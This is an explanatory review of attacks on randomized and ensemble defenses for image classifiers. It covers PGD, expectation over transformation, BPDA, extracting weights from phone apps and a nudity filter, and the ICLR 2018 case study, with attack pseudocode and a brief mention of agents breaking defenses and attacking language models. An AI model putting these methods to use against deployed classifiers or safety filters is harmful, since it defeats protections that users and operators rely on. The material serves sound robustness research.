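# Randomized and ensemble inference as defenses against attackers who hold the weights

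## What an attacker with the weights can do, and where a defender can add randomness

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Its behavior depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that the developer sets by training and normally doesn't change afterward. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. The changed picture usually looks the same to a person.

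Randomized inference and ensemble inference are two kinds of defense against such inputs. Randomized inference adds chance to every prediction, for example by adding noise to the picture or picking one of several models at random. Ensemble inference combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. The hardest opponent for both is the weight holder, an attacker who has the model's architecture and weights and knows how the defense works. Most of the literature uses the term "white-box attacker" instead.

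### How the attack works

Training relies on a loss function, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a bad answer for a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each weight, and then nudges every weight the opposite way. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that an attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and nudge the pixels to raise the loss.

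The weights are useful to an attacker because one backward pass through the network gives the direction in which to change every pixel. Without them, an attacker has to estimate those directions by sending in many slightly different pictures and comparing the outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that, at a common limit on how much the picture can change, attacks with the weights generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks without them can easily take over 100,000 queries.

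Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as an optimization problem. Let $\delta$ be the change to the picture and $S$ the set of changes the rules allow. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly, so attackers climb. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD; the name has "descent" in it because one can equally say that the attacker minimizes the negative loss). One step is

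$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, sgn keeps only its signs, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves anything outside the allowed set back to the nearest allowed point.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a limit of 8/255 per value and a step size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colors, so it has 3,072 values, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. Suppose one value is 100 and has a positive gradient, and its neighbor is 57 and has a negative gradient. The first step raises the 100 to 102 and lowers the 57 to 55. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by two levels at the same time,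 whatever the gradient's size. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the changed picture because the best directions may have shifted. If the first value keeps rising, it reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to the limit of 108.

To test whether PGD finds changes close to the worst allowed, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The end points lay far apart but had very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for ordinary networks, but it assumes that the gradients lead toward higher loss. Some defenses cause gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer guide an attack to them, so PGD's failure is little evidence of safety.

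### How attackers come to hold the weights

Some developers publish their weights. Others ship them inside an app or an operating system, where attackers can often extract them. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), Sun and colleagues found in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) that 41% of apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones still allowed extraction. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey of more than 200,000 Android apps, which yielded 16,500 models. The paper also cautions that methods that pull a model out of memory or infer it from side effects such as timing work in the laboratory but frequently fail on real apps.

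Apple's own system models are no harder to read. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple system images and devices and found that 368 exposed their weights in plain form. The paper reports that an attacker with administrator rights on an otherwise ordinary device can read every model file on it.

Phone model formats leave out the gradient calculation that PGD needs, but an attacker who extracts a model file can usually restore it. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) built a tool to do this in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. Existing converters converted only 16 of 244 models taken from Android apps, while theirs converted 92.6%. Earlier attackers had worked on a similar public model and hoped that the result would carry over. Attacking the recovered model directly raised the success rate from 10.23% to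 89.03%, with changes a hundred times smaller.

Guyomard and colleagues of the security company Skyld AI carried out the whole attack on a deployed system. They extracted the image model from an Android service that detects nudity, ran PGD on a private copy, and sent the resulting pictures to a phone, where Google Messages blurred harmless photographs as explicit. They showed this on one phone model, but point out that all Android devices share the same classifier, so an attacker can compute a picture once and reuse it.

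Defenders of on-device models have mostly worked on preventing theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that about a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers did. If an attacker steals the model anyway, any remaining robustness has to come from the inference procedure.

### Budgets, and two kinds of accuracy

A robustness figure means little without the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Two kinds of budget are common. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each input value to $\varepsilon$, as in the worked example. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to $\varepsilon$.

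The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow quite different attacks. On a CIFAR-10 picture, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A usual ℓ2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 brightness levels to every value or 127 levels to a single value. Results under one budget therefore do not carry over to the other. Carlini and colleagues concede that neither budget describes real attackers very well, but they argue for using them anyway because a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

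Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack, because failing to find an adversarial example near a picture doesn't prove that none exists. A new attack can lower this bound but not raise it, since the adversarial examples from older attacks still work. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if a defense first reported 99% and a later attack brought it to 80%, the figure is 80% and the original result was wrong.

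Certified accuracy bounds the same quantity from below. It is the share of test pictures for which the model answers correctly and someone has a proof that no change within a given radius alters the answer. New attacks cannot lower it, provided the proof is sound. It does cover only the pictures that the evaluator certified, and the certified figure may lie far under the measured one. (Voting over many noisy copies of an input gives one such proof, by way of randomized smoothing.)

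Only the strongest attack counts, so the value of a robustness measurement depends on which attack was used. An adaptive attack is one designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Running standard PGD with default settings against a new defense is not adaptive, and Carlini and colleagues consider such tests of very limited use. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defender should assume the opponent knows the mechanism and should keep secret at most something small and easy to replace. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also includes adaptive attacks in its definition of the white-box setting.

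The baseline for all of this is adversarial training. The developer runs an attack such as PGD on the training pictures and trains the network to give the correct labels for the altered versions. In symbols, the attacker's maximum now sits inside the developer's minimum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training in 2017. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their robustness lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures to 82–94%, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary reference model. A randomized or ensemble defense has to be compared with those numbers. If its accuracy is 30% under a good adaptive attack, plain adversarial training does better with one network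 and one run.

### Where chance and multiplicity can enter

Defenders have tried adding randomness at nearly every stage of a prediction. The earliest stage is the input, where the system adds noise to the image or applies a random transformation, such as resizing, before classifying it. This is the easiest option to add to an existing system because it leaves the network unchanged. The system can also disturb the computation inside the network, for example by switching off randomly chosen activations (the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next) or by adding noise to the weights.

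A defender with several trained models can pick one at random for each input, or run all of them and average their outputs or take a vote. Averaging or voting over fixed models adds no randomness, so an attacker with the weights can treat the ensemble as one large network and compute gradients through the average. Any protection the ensemble gives comes from disagreement among its models, because a change that fools one may not fool most of them. Some designs combine the two ideas by taking a vote over many random runs of a single model.

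The last place a defender can add randomness is the hardware. Analog chips compute with physical quantities such as currents, and their results vary slightly from one run to the next even when the software adds no randomness.

Randomness disrupts PGD because each run uses new random values, so an attacker who follows the gradient from a single run at each step may not make steady progress. Averaging gradients over many runs, called expectation over transformation (EOT), restores a usable direction. Attackers without the weights find randomness harder to overcome. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind of model to defeat gradient-free attacks. A defense can therefore do well in tests that only query the model and still fail against an attacker who has the weights.

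### The distribution and the draw

In most of these studies, the attacker has the weights but not the draw, which is the particular set of random values that the system uses in one inference. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets out the usual threat model, in which the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the defense, "but not test-time randomness (only the distribution)". The distribution is the rule for producing the random values, for instance "Gaussian noise of this strength on every pixel".

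The difference can decide everything. Take a defender with two models, A and B, who flips a fair coin for each input. Suppose one change to the picture fools only A, another fools only B, and no allowed change fools both. An attacker who knows that the coin is fair, and no more, succeeds half the time. An attacker who sees how the coin has landed succeeds every time. Writing $r$ for the draw, the general relation is

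$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y; r)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y; r)\Big].$$

On the left, the attacker must use one change for all draws, while on the right the attacker can tailor a change to each draw. The difference in loss between the two sides is the protection gained by keeping the draw unknown. It may be large, as with the coin, or close to zero if one change works for almost every draw.

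Carlini and colleagues think it is fair for a defender to keep a secret from the attacker if the secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random values chosen fresh at each inference meet both conditions. Carlini and colleagues also ask defenders to state what they assume the attacker knows about the randomness.

The assumption is natural for an attack on someone else's device, because the attacker prepares a picture on a private copy of the model and sends it, and the receiving phone makes its random draw after the picture arrives. The nudity filter was such a case, although it used no randomness. Getting the picture onto the phone is often the difficult part. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), rates control over another user's inputs as a strong assumption, because users normally decide what their own phones process.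 Messages are an exception, since strangers can send them.

The assumption that an attacker cannot read or fix the random draw may be false on the attacker's own device. A phone's owner may want an app to accept a picture that it should reject, and the app makes its random draw on the owner's hardware. Huang and colleagues consider it practical for attackers to observe a model's execution on their own instrumented devices, but much harder on another user's. NIST gives the random number generator as an example of code that an attacker might modify. An attacker who can read or fix the draw faces a deterministic model and can use ordinary PGD against it. Evaluators already fix the draw on purpose. Carlini and colleagues advise them to freeze the randomness at one value and check that the attack succeeds. If it fails, they should suspect the attack, because it is expected to succeed when the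 draw is known.

An owner may also be able to change the model directly. On a jailbroken virtual device, Agyemang and colleagues overwrote 16 bytes in the weight file of an Apple model that organizes suggestions, which flipped the output for seven of eight test inputs. Someone who can do that doesn't need an adversarial example. Control of the random draw matters most when an attacker can watch or steer the random numbers but cannot get away with replacing the model or its answer.

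## Random resizing and padding, and the averaged-gradient attack that broke it

A defender can randomize a prediction without changing the network by randomly resizing and repositioning the picture first. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a defense for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each prediction, the defense picks a random whole number $r$ from 299 to 330, resizes the 299 × 299 pixel picture to $r \times r$, and places it at random inside a 331 × 331 square of zeros.

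A picture of size $r$ fits into that square at $(332-r)^2$ positions, which is 1,089 for the smallest size and only 4 for the largest. Adding up all the sizes gives the number of possible patterns:

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

The defense needs no retraining and adds almost no computation. Xie and colleagues tested it on 5,000 images that all four of their networks had classified correctly without it. With the defense, the networks still classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of the images correctly, depending on the network. They expected it to stop iterative attacks because such attacks fit their changes closely to one fixed network, so a small shift of the image might make those changes ineffective.

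### What the defense survived at first

Xie and colleagues tested three attackers with different levels of knowledge. The first ignored the random layers. The second computed the change for a single fixed pattern, with the picture in the center. The third and best informed looked for one change that would work on 21 fixed patterns at once, made from five sizes and up to five positions. The defense then drew fresh random patterns against each attacker. Inception-v3, a standard image network, had the following accuracies under these attacks:

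| Attack | Random layers ignored | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget of 10 brightness levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full budget in the direction of the gradient's signs. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack take many steps to find a small change just large enough to fool the network. This probably explains part of their failure here, because a picture that has barely crossed the boundary between two labels can easily cross back when it is shifted. In a side experiment, resizing the picture by a single pixel restored accuracy against Carlini–Wagner to 97.8%.

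The strongest attack on this network therefore reduced its accuracy to 32.8%. On the same altered pictures, accuracy was 30.4% with the 21 patterns that the attacker had prepared for, so the fresh randomness added only 2.4 percentage points against FGSM.

Xie and colleagues combined random resizing and padding with an adversarially trained network and averaged the outputs over 30 random patterns. They came second of 107 teams in a 2017 contest that tested defenses against 156 attacks. The adversarially trained network alone came 56th.

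"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" considered an attacker who takes all 12,528 resizing and padding patterns into account, and said this would be the strongest attack. But it called the attack "computationally impossible", because fooling so many patterns at once would take an extremely long time and "may not even converge".

### Averaging over the randomness

The method that overcame this objection was originally designed for a different problem. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) as a way to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. Camera position, lighting and sensor noise all change the picture at random, much as a randomized defense does. Using EOT, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs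 from different viewpoints.

Against a randomized defense, EOT works as follows. Let $t$ be one random transformation, here one choice of size and position, and let $T$ be the distribution it comes from. Since the draw is unknown, the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\big].$$

PGD needs the gradient of this average. Write $x' = x+\delta$ and let $p(t)$ be the probability of each pattern. The average is then an ordinary weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

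$$\nabla_{x'} \sum_t p(t)\, L(\theta, t(x'), y) = \sum_t p(t)\, \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, t(x'), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, t(x'), y)\big].$$

The weights $p(t)$ are constants when taking the gradient because the defense chooses size and position independently of the picture's content. If the weights depended on $x'$, the formula would need another term. For continuous randomness such as Gaussian noise, the sum becomes an integral, and the gradient can still be moved inside it under mild smoothness conditions.

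Each gradient on the right is easy to compute because resizing makes every new pixel a weighted sum of old ones, and padding adds constants. The attacker runs one backward pass through the network, discards the part of the gradient that falls on the padding, and maps the rest back onto the original pixels.

Computing all 12,528 gradients at every step would be slow, though hardly impossible. A hundred steps would take about 1.25 million backward passes, or three and a half hours per picture on a machine that does 100 a second. The attacker can avoid most of this work by drawing $k$ patterns at random and averaging their gradients:

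$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, t_i(x'), y), \qquad t_i \sim T.$$

This estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The error also depends on how much the gradients vary between patterns, but not on how many patterns exist. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. With 30 samples per step, the hundred steps take 3,000 backward passes instead of 1.25 million.

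The estimate then replaces the ordinary gradient in PGD:

```
x_adv = x
repeat N times:
    g = 0
    repeat k times:
        t = new random size and position
        g = g + gradient of L(theta, t(x_adv), y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + step_size * sign(g / k)
    x_adv = nearest picture within the budget eps of x
return x_adv
```

To push the model toward a specific wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

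A small made-up case shows what the averaging does. Suppose that a defense has only five patterns, all equally likely, and that the gradients for two of the pixels are these:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 | Pattern 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | +1.1 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Pixel B | −0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The attacker should brighten A and darken B. An attacker who sampled only pattern 2 and followed its gradient would do the opposite on both pixels. For B, three of the five patterns give gradients with the wrong sign, and the average is negative only because the other two gradients are larger in magnitude. The pseudocode averages the gradients before taking the sign because counting the signs alone would give the wrong answer for B.

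An attacker who samples the patterns gets a noisy version of the last column. For pixel A the gradients have a standard deviation of about 0.77, so the average of 10 samples has an error of about 0.24 and the right sign roughly four times in five. With 40 samples the error falls to 0.12 and the sign is right about 95% of the time. The attacker doesn't need every sign to be right, because a 299 × 299 color picture has 268,203 values and a step helps as long as the correct moves outweigh the wrong ones. (Later researchers have questioned whether attackers needed the averaging at all, since PGD takes many steps and some of the noise cancels out along the way.)

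### The result

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran EOT against the resize-and-pad defense on Inception-v3, using ImageNet. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, which is about 8 brightness levels. An earlier attack had left accuracy at 32.8% with a larger budget of 10 levels. The new task was also harder, because the researchers had to make the model give a specific wrong label chosen at random.

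The scoring was also strict, because a picture counted as broken only if the model misclassified it in all 10 runs, each with fresh randomness. A change that fools the model under 90% of the resizing and padding patterns passes this test only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. For the model to misclassify almost every picture in all 10 runs, the changes must work on well over 99% of the patterns.

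This also settles the worry about convergence, because it shows that a single change can fool practically all the patterns. Keeping the draw secret gave no protection, since accuracy was already zero without the attacker knowing it. The attack probably works because the patterns are too similar. The defense barely affects accuracy on unaltered pictures because the network gives nearly the same output wherever the picture sits, so a change that exploits the network in one position can also exploit it in the others.

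Xie and colleagues had already tested a similar attack that used a fixed set of 21 patterns. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner conclude that this earlier attack overfitted to those patterns, and the original figures support their conclusion. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 0.6% on the 21 patterns the attacker had used but 62.9% on new ones. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so it cannot overfit to a fixed set.

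The 0.0% applies to the defense on an ordinary network. The contest entry also used adversarial training, and any robustness from that training would remain after an attacker overcame the randomness.

### Crops, dropped pixels and quilts

EOT assumes that the attacker can compute a gradient through each transformation. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to prevent that. They argued that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable, meaning that it has no usable gradient. They studied five transformations, three of them with randomness:

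- **Random crops.** The defense cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture, enlarges each to full size, and averages the network's outputs.
- **Pixel dropping.** The defense discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest by a method called total variance minimization.
- **Image quilting.** The defense replaces the picture piece by piece with patches of 5 × 5 pixels from a database of a million patches, all taken from unaltered photographs. For each piece it picks one of the 10 most similar patches at random, then cuts the overlaps so that the seams don't show.

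To rebuild the picture after pixel dropping, the defense solves a small optimization problem of its own:

$$\min_z\ \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z).$$

$M$ is 1 for pixels that the defense kept and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term holds the new picture $z$ close to the kept pixels. The second, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so it favors smooth pictures. Small adversarial changes look like fine-grained noise, so smoothing removes much of them. Quilting goes further and lets none of the attacker's pixels reach the network.

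Guo and colleagues retrained the network on transformed pictures and attacked it with four standard methods. Accuracy under these attacks was 41–50% with random crops, 31–48% with pixel dropping and 31–40% with quilting. On unaltered pictures it was 65–70%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network. The attacker had the weights but did not know about the transformation, so the tests did not cover a weight holder who knows about it.

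### Attacking a step that has no gradient

The difficulty is easiest to see with a reduced number of brightness levels, one of the two non-random transformations that Guo and colleagues tested (the other was JPEG compression). If the defense rounds every value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, 125 becomes 109. Raising 125 to 127 still gives 109, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the value unchanged. Yet raising 125 by four, to 129, raises the output by 37, to 146, and the gradient at 125 doesn't reflect that jump.

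Athalye, Carlini and Wagner answer this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write the defended model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the transformation and $f$ the network. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f(g(x)),$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The right-hand factor is an ordinary network gradient, and only $J_g$ is missing or useless. But a defense of this kind has to leave the picture recognizable, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the function $x \mapsto x$ has the identity matrix as its derivative. The attacker puts the identity in place of $J_g$ and gets

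$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The attacker runs the true transformation forward, computes the network's gradient at the transformed picture, and applies that gradient directly to the original pixels. In the rounding example, the attacker assumes a slope of one where the true slope is zero. If a brighter pixel would make the network's output worse, the attacker keeps brightening it, and after two steps of two levels each, the pixel crosses the threshold and its rounded value jumps.

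The identity is the simplest replacement, but when a step changes the form of its input, the attacker can use any smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker makes this replacement only on the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the smooth function on both passes was many times less effective against one defense and useless against another, because the attacker then optimizes against a system other than the one deployed. BPDA needs a reasonably close approximation, so transformations that distort the image heavily are harder to attack this way.

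BPDA and EOT can be combined by averaging the approximate gradients over many random draws. The three researchers used EOT alone on random crops, BPDA alone on rounding and JPEG compression, and both together on pixel dropping and quilting. The strongest of these defenses fell to 0% accuracy at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, a change whose Euclidean length is 1% of the image's. In the original tests, the best defenses had kept over 60% accuracy at that budget. The defenders suggested that quilting might hold up better if the attacker lacked complete information about the exact process, but the defense would then depend partly on secrecy.

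### Seven of nine

The two defenses were part of a larger case study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers reported robustness against attackers with the weights but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defense's design rather than from what the network happens to learn in training.

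The study distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step. Stochastic gradients are unreliable because of randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control in very long computations. The accuracies below were measured under the new attacks, or under ordinary strong attacks for the two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients.

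| Defense | Data | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each value becomes a row of 0s and 1s) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Crops, pixel dropping, quilting | ImageNet | 1% of picture's length (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
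| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the picture with a generated one) | MNIST digits | 0.005 per pixel (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The study counts six of the seven defenses as completely circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented. Only adversarial training, in its two versions, kept its reported robustness.

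Some of the broken defenses offered adversarial training as an optional addition, so the effect of the obfuscation can be assessed separately. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network, and thermometer encoding made such a network less robust. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below adversarial training without the encoding. Gradient masking can damage training as well as testing. In this case, the developers trained the network against a weak attack that struggled with the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

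### Signs that gradients are misleading

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list four results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack before crediting the defense.

1. **One step beats many.** An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and more, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. **Attacks without the weights beat attacks with them.** Thermometer encoding showed this in its developers' own tests. Adversarial examples computed on a different network brought its accuracy to 67%, while the attack that used its own weights left 80%.
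3. **An unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.** An attacker who may change the picture without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so any accuracy that remains is a failure of the attack.
4. **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** The study suggests trying 100,000 or more random changes within the budget.

The figures for resizing and padding seem to show the first sign, a one-step attack working better than an iterative one. Accuracy was 32.8% after one-step FGSM and 62.9% after the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack. But the results aren't directly comparable, because the two attacks used different budgets and Carlini–Wagner looked for the smallest change that would fool the model. Running PGD at the FGSM budget would have been a fairer test.

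Every gradient-masking defense known to the three researchers showed at least one of the signs. They don't claim that the list catches all cases, so a defense that passes still needs an adaptive attack. They also don't consider a defense more robust because it takes ten seconds to break instead of one, if attacks succeed equally often. By that standard, the claim that an attack was "computationally impossible" would have been a weak argument for random resizing and padding even if the attack had needed all 12,528 patterns.

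Writing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, but language-model agents can now do some of this work. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoAdvExBench* that a group of agents could break 37% of real-world defenses using the defenses' published code. Agents have improved since then. With access to the weights, those in *Claudini* (2026) invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

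## Stochastic activations: random pruning and noise inside the network

Random resizing leaves the network untouched, but defenders can also randomly disturb the activations inside it. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed an early design, SAP, in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They argued that the attacker and the defender play a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy is generally random. This is a reason to consider randomness, but it doesn't show that SAP's version of it is a good strategy.

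### How the pruning works

In each layer, SAP gives every activation $h_j$ a probability in proportion to its magnitude:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

It then makes $r$ random draws with these probabilities, putting each activation back after it is drawn. Activations that come up at least once survive, and SAP sets the others to zero. The chance of surviving is $1-(1-p_j)^r$, and SAP divides each survivor by that chance. For a made-up layer with four activations and four draws, the numbers are:

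| Activation | Chance per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 87% | 4.60 |
| 3 | 30% | 76% | 3.95 |
| 2 | 20% | 59% | 3.39 |
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 2.91 |

The division keeps each activation at its original value on average. Without it, the four values would add up to about 7.3 on average instead of 10, and the next layer would receive a weaker signal than it was trained on. In a purely linear network, the division would also preserve the average output. Real networks aren't linear, but Dhillon and colleagues found that a network with SAP performs much like the original if it makes enough draws, so they could add SAP to a trained network without retraining. Dropout, an older technique that drops all activations with equal probability, gave little extra robustness in their tests.

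### Why it looked strong, and how it fell

The main tests used FGSM, the one-step attack, on a CIFAR-10 network with 89.8% accuracy. Changing pixels by up to two brightness levels cut the unprotected network's accuracy to 56.4%. SAP kept accuracy higher when the changes were small.

FGSM is a weak test because its single step relies on the loss rising linearly across the whole budget. If the best direction changes along the way, the attacker can't adjust. Randomness makes this worse because a noisy gradient can have the wrong sign for some pixel. FGSM then moves that pixel by the full budget in the wrong direction, whereas PGD can reverse the mistake at a later step.

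Athalye and colleagues criticized the SAP evaluation for using only a single-step attack, and noted that the gradient from one random run is unreliable. This is slightly unfair, because Dhillon and colleagues had averaged their gradients over several random runs and also plotted one iterative attack, which they said took much more computation and was noisier than the same attack on an ordinary network. But most of their evidence did come from FGSM, which is a single-step attack.

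Athalye and colleagues broke SAP using PGD with EOT, averaging the gradient over 10 random runs at each step. They also had to fix a numerical fault in which the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, making the gradients explode. The rescaling probably caused this, since SAP divides by an activation's chance of surviving, which is almost zero when the activation is near zero.

With both changes, accuracy fell to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about four brightness levels, and to 0% at 0.031. Under the strict scoring used for random resizing, which required 10 errors in 10 runs, accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10%. Pruning more or fewer activations made little difference.

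Dhillon and colleagues also applied SAP to an adversarially trained network. SAP made almost no difference at small budgets but raised accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points at budgets of 16 and 32 levels, far above the 2 levels used in training. These figures also come from FGSM, so they are weak evidence that SAP adds anything to adversarial training.

### Noise that the network learns to use

SAP's randomness follows a fixed rule. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, instead let training set the strength of the noise. Their method, PNI, adds Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of each layer:

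$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $v_i$ is one weight or activation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the values in that layer, and $\alpha$ is a number the network learns along with its weights. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The network learns $\alpha$ during adversarial training, so every PNI network is also adversarially trained.

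Training with the noise matters because a network trained without it tolerates very little. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 at test time reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. Training with noise restored its accuracy.

Adding noise to the weights amounts to random weight sampling, since every prediction uses new weights drawn from a normal distribution around the trained ones. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of inputs $h$, independent noise on its weights changes the sum by a random amount with standard deviation $\alpha\sigma\|h\|_2$. The noise in the sum therefore grows with the magnitude of $h$, whereas the size of noise added directly to the activations doesn't depend on the individual input.

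Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested both versions against the right baseline, the same network with the same adversarial training and no noise. They used 100 classes of ImageNet, PGD with 10 steps and five restarts, and 25 samples per step for EOT. These are some of their results at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | PGD | PGD with EOT |
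|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | (nothing to average) |
| Noise on weights, one $\alpha$ per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise on weights, one $\alpha$ per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise on activations, one $\alpha$ per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add between 4 and 12 points. Under EOT, all three noisy networks do worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues trained 16 noisy networks, including some vision transformers (a different architecture), and every one showed this reversal. The remaining 44.50% appears to be real robustness under this attack, but adversarial training alone gave more.

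The noisy networks are also more accurate on unaltered pictures, probably because the noise weakened the attack used during training, so the networks learned less robustness and gave up less ordinary accuracy in exchange. Thermometer encoding had failed in a similar way.

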